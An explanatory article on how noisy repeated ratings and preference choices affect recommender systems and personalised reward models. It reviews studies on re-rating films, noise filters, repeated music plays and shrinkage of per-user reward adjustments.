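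| Second question | Film she has rated | A second horror film | Any other horror film |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| The same film again | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| The second film | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.200 |

Asking a user to rate the same film again helps more with that film than asking her to rate a new one. Rating the new film helps much more with the new film and slightly more with all the others. Even if her tastes in different films were unrelated, a first rating of the new film would reduce the error for that film by 0.083, while a second rating of the old film would reduce the error for the old film by only 0.042.

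The advantage of asking about new films, rather than the same film again, grows with the number of questions. If we estimate how much Ann likes horror by averaging ten ratings of one film, the error is 0.15, because her quirk about that film never averages out. Averaging her ratings of ten different films gives an error of 0.06.

Repeat ratings are worth asking for when one item matters much more than the rest, such as a song a service will play to a user every morning. They are also needed to measure noise, and they help clean the ratings a service uses to test its predictions. Most services should therefore ask mainly about new items, with a small random sample of repeats.

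### Cleaning ratings by asking again

*Rate it again* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2009) tested whether asking people to re-rate films improves recommendations. The researchers used the new ratings to clean the original ones and reported very significant improvements in the accuracy of common recommendation algorithms. The group's re-rating study had 118 users and three rounds of ratings. Because asking users to re-rate everything is impractical, the researchers also measured the benefit of re-rating only part of the data.

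The patent application *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2011) describes how a service can handle two ratings of the same item by the same user. If the ratings match, the service keeps that rating. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it deletes the original. Otherwise it keeps the rating closer to the middle of the scale.

Keeping the milder rating is a crude form of shrinkage, but it pulls ratings towards the middle of the scale instead of towards the film's average. Suppose Ann gives five stars and then four to a film that averages 4.6. The method keeps the four, but with the variances in our example, the best estimate is halfway between her average of 4.5 and the film's 4.6, or 4.55.

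The patent application recommends asking users again about their extreme ratings. Users rate less consistently in the middle of the scale, but the researchers found that cleaning extreme ratings improved accuracy more. They suggest that extreme ratings have more influence on recommendations, and that RMSE penalises the large errors these ratings tend to produce.

Shrinking ratings toward the film's average might capture some of this benefit without asking anyone again. In our example, on average, two-thirds of a single rating's distance from the film's average is noise. A rating 1.5 stars above the average is therefore typically a full star too high, and a service that uses it unadjusted has a lot to gain from a second rating. A service that shrinks ratings has already made that correction and, in a model with normal distributions, gains as much from re-asking about mild ratings as about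 extreme ones.

The application also recommends asking the most inconsistent users to re-rate. This suits a service that takes ratings at face value, because averaging two ratings halves the noise variance, which helps most when the noise is large. With the best mix, a second rating is most useful when the user's noise variance is about 1.4 times *v*. Ratings from much noisier users contain too little information to be worth asking for.

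### Removing "noise" without asking again

Many recommender researchers try to remove noise from individual ratings. A typical method flags a rating that doesn't fit the rest of the data, such as a low rating from a generous user for a popular film, and deletes it or replaces it with a prediction. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* (Al Jurdi, Bou Abdo and colleagues, 2021) compared a widely used filter of this kind with much simpler ways of deleting about the same number of ratings. The table shows the RMSE for two of the paper's four datasets.

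| Treatment | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.961 | 0.939 |
| Noise filter | 0.873 | 0.840 |
| Delete random ratings (150 runs) | 0.952–0.979 | 0.939–0.945 |
| Delete the highest ratings | 0.918 | 0.884 |
| Delete middle ratings | 0.989 | 0.965 |
| Delete the lowest ratings | 0.777 | 0.752 |

Deleting the lowest ratings gave the smallest error in all four datasets, although there is no reason to think that people who dislike a film are rating it by mistake. The error probably fell because the low ratings were also deleted from the test data, which left a narrower range to predict. A lower RMSE after filtering is therefore poor evidence that a filter has removed noise.

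Al Jurdi and colleagues go further and conclude that random deletion can match a noise filter. Their results don't support this, since none of the random runs performed nearly as well as the filter. Deleting the lowest ratings, which is not random, did beat the filter.

Filtering can reduce the measured error even when the ratings contain no noise. Suppose ratings follow a normal distribution with a total variance of 0.75. If a service deletes every rating more than one star from the film's average, it loses about 25% of the ratings. The RMSE from predicting the average then falls from 0.87 to 0.53, whether the variation was all noise, all preference or a mixture. If it was all preference, the filter has removed ratings from the users who most needed personalised predictions.

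### Learning from repeated listening

Music services get repeated feedback on the same song without asking for it. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) uses about 11 million plays and skips by 40,600 users of the streaming service Deezer. It counts a song as played if the user listened for at least 30 seconds, and as skipped otherwise.

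Recommenders often count more plays of a song as stronger evidence that the user likes it. In the Deezer data, the share of users who listened instead of skipping rose until they had played a song about ten times, then fell. That share was also highest about a day after the last play. The researchers attribute the rise to growing familiarity and the fall to boredom. If they are right, replays are not strictly repeated answers, because playing a song changes how much a person likes it.

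They estimated the probability of listening for each combination of play count and time since the last play, and the uncertainty of each estimate. They gave more weight to plays in situations where people reliably listened. They tested whether a standard recommender could predict two new songs that each user later played. On Deezer, the share of these songs in its top ten suggestions rose from 2.39% with ordinary play counts to 2.47% with the best new weighting. On data from Last.fm, another music service, it rose from 3.43% with the best ordinary weighting to 3.51%.

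These gains are only 2–3% relative, and a different version of the method was best on each dataset. The gains were statistically significant across repeated training runs, but that test doesn't show how much the results would vary with a different sample of users. Most user-song pairs in the data had only one play, which limits how much any method based on repeat plays could help.

The weights also depend on how users behave on average, not on how consistent each person is. The method therefore gives less weight to the plays of someone who never tires of a favourite song, as Sguerra and colleagues acknowledge, even though that person's preference may be unusually stable.

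### When should one answer override the majority?

Language-model companies usually work with comparisons and face a similar trade-off. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likens pooled training to assuming a single user with everyone's average preferences. Whether a company should depart from that average for Ann depends on how reliable her answers are and how large the majority is.

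Suppose 60% of users prefer concise replies, 40% prefer detailed ones, and each user picks the style they prefer 80% of the time. Giving everyone concise replies suits 60% of users, while giving each user the style they picked once suits 80%. But if 90% of users prefer concise replies, following a single pick still suits only 80%, so it's better to give everyone concise replies.

A user's single answer should override the majority preference only if the probability that the answer is right exceeds the majority's share. With a 90% majority against detailed replies, Ann would have to choose the detailed reply twice in a row before it became more likely than not (64%) that she preferred detail. Giving detailed replies only to users who choose them twice in a row raises the share of users who get their preferred style from 90% to 92.8%.

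If people picked their preferred style only 60% of the time, Ann's choices of detailed replies would have to outnumber her choices of concise ones by six. A company therefore needs to know the retest agreement, which is how often people make the same choice when asked again (68% in the first case and 52% in the second), to decide how many answers to wait for.

### Do personalised reward models beat pooled ones?

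Published comparisons differ on how much personalisation helps. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports large gains from describing each user's preferences with a few shared features. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, this method improved AUC (a measure of how well a model's scores separate preferred replies from rejected ones) by 10–15% over a pooled reward model. A separate model for each user did poorly, which fits the shrinkage formula because a separate model doesn't use other people's answers.

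Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personalisation. They trained a shared reward model on 140 people from the Community Alignment dataset, then adapted it to 60 new people using 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons each. Adaptation never beat the shared model, and with five comparisons it reduced accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, apparently because it was fitting noise. Personalisation also did not help the 37 people who had given at least 250 comparisons.

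The shared model beat the original reward model by 2.9 points on the new people. So the comparisons did contain useful information about preferences, but the method learned only what people had in common. LoRe, the earlier personalised method, fitted its training data too closely. It matched 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of new ones, about three points below the original model.

It's hard to say why the two studies disagree, because they used different methods and different pooled models, and personalisation has more room to help when the pooled model is weak. Ma and colleagues found that adding a user profile to a reward model helped with some base models but not others, so the user's data may matter less than the model's ability to use it.

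### Personal scores and personal preferences

Gains on ratings are better established, but they may come mainly from how people use the scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people had given to chatbot replies in the PRISM dataset. It adjusts a shared reward model's prediction for each person using an offset, for how generously they rate, and a slope, for how far apart they score good and bad replies. It then shrinks both towards the population average.

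| Method | RMSE on held-back scores |
|---|---|
| Same adjustment for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate adjustment for each person | 23.73 |
| Shrunken adjustment for each person | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the RMSE by 8.6%. When Raj trained on each person's earlier scores and tested on later ones, it reduced the RMSE by 7.6%, so most of the differences between people persisted into the later scores.

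Separate adjustments needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common adjustment, while shrunken adjustments beat it from five onwards. With about three ratings, shrinkage was worse than treating everyone alike. Shrinkage with the best weights can't be worse on average, so the estimated weights were probably wrong. Fitting two numbers to three ratings leaves very little information about noise.

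Shrinkage helped 72% of people and hurt 28%. Raj warns that it most strongly pulls people with few ratings towards the average, which could matter if those people come disproportionately from underrepresented groups.

A short pilot can predict whether personalisation will be worthwhile. In our film example, the best mix reduces the error of the population average by

*v* × *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* = *nv*/*s*.

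Raj uses a version of this formula that covers both offsets and slopes. For PRISM it predicted a gain of 8.4%, close to the observed 8.6%, and it was equally close on three other sets of ratings. But on MultiPref, which records ordered preferences instead of numerical scores, it predicted 18.0% and the actual gain was 0.5%. The formula assumes that differences between people are normally distributed, which is not always true of ordered preferences.

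Adjusting the predicted scores for each person with an offset and a positive slope lowered the RMSE, but it didn't improve predictions of which of two replies that person would prefer. Accuracy was 68.3% with or without the adjustments, because they can't change the order of the replies. Offsets alone reduced the RMSE by 7.5%, so most of the gain came from learning how generous people were with their scores.

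This helps reconcile Raj's results with those of Eldagla and colleagues, who also found no benefit from personal preferences on PRISM. A person's offset cancels when they compare two replies, so a dataset can contain large, stable differences between people's scores but few detectable differences in which replies they prefer. A company with such data has good reason to personalise if it wants to predict scores, but much less reason if it wants to choose better replies for each user.

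Neither study had people repeat their answers. Raj reports that real differences between people's slopes were about 16 times as large as the noise in them, but this estimate comes from a statistical model of single ratings, which could count a person's lasting reactions to particular replies as noise. The repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM can't show how noisy answers usually are, because their search left out everyone who answered consistently. Without a random sample of repeated answers, a company can't tell whether personalisation failed because users agree or because their answers are too noisy to show how they differ.
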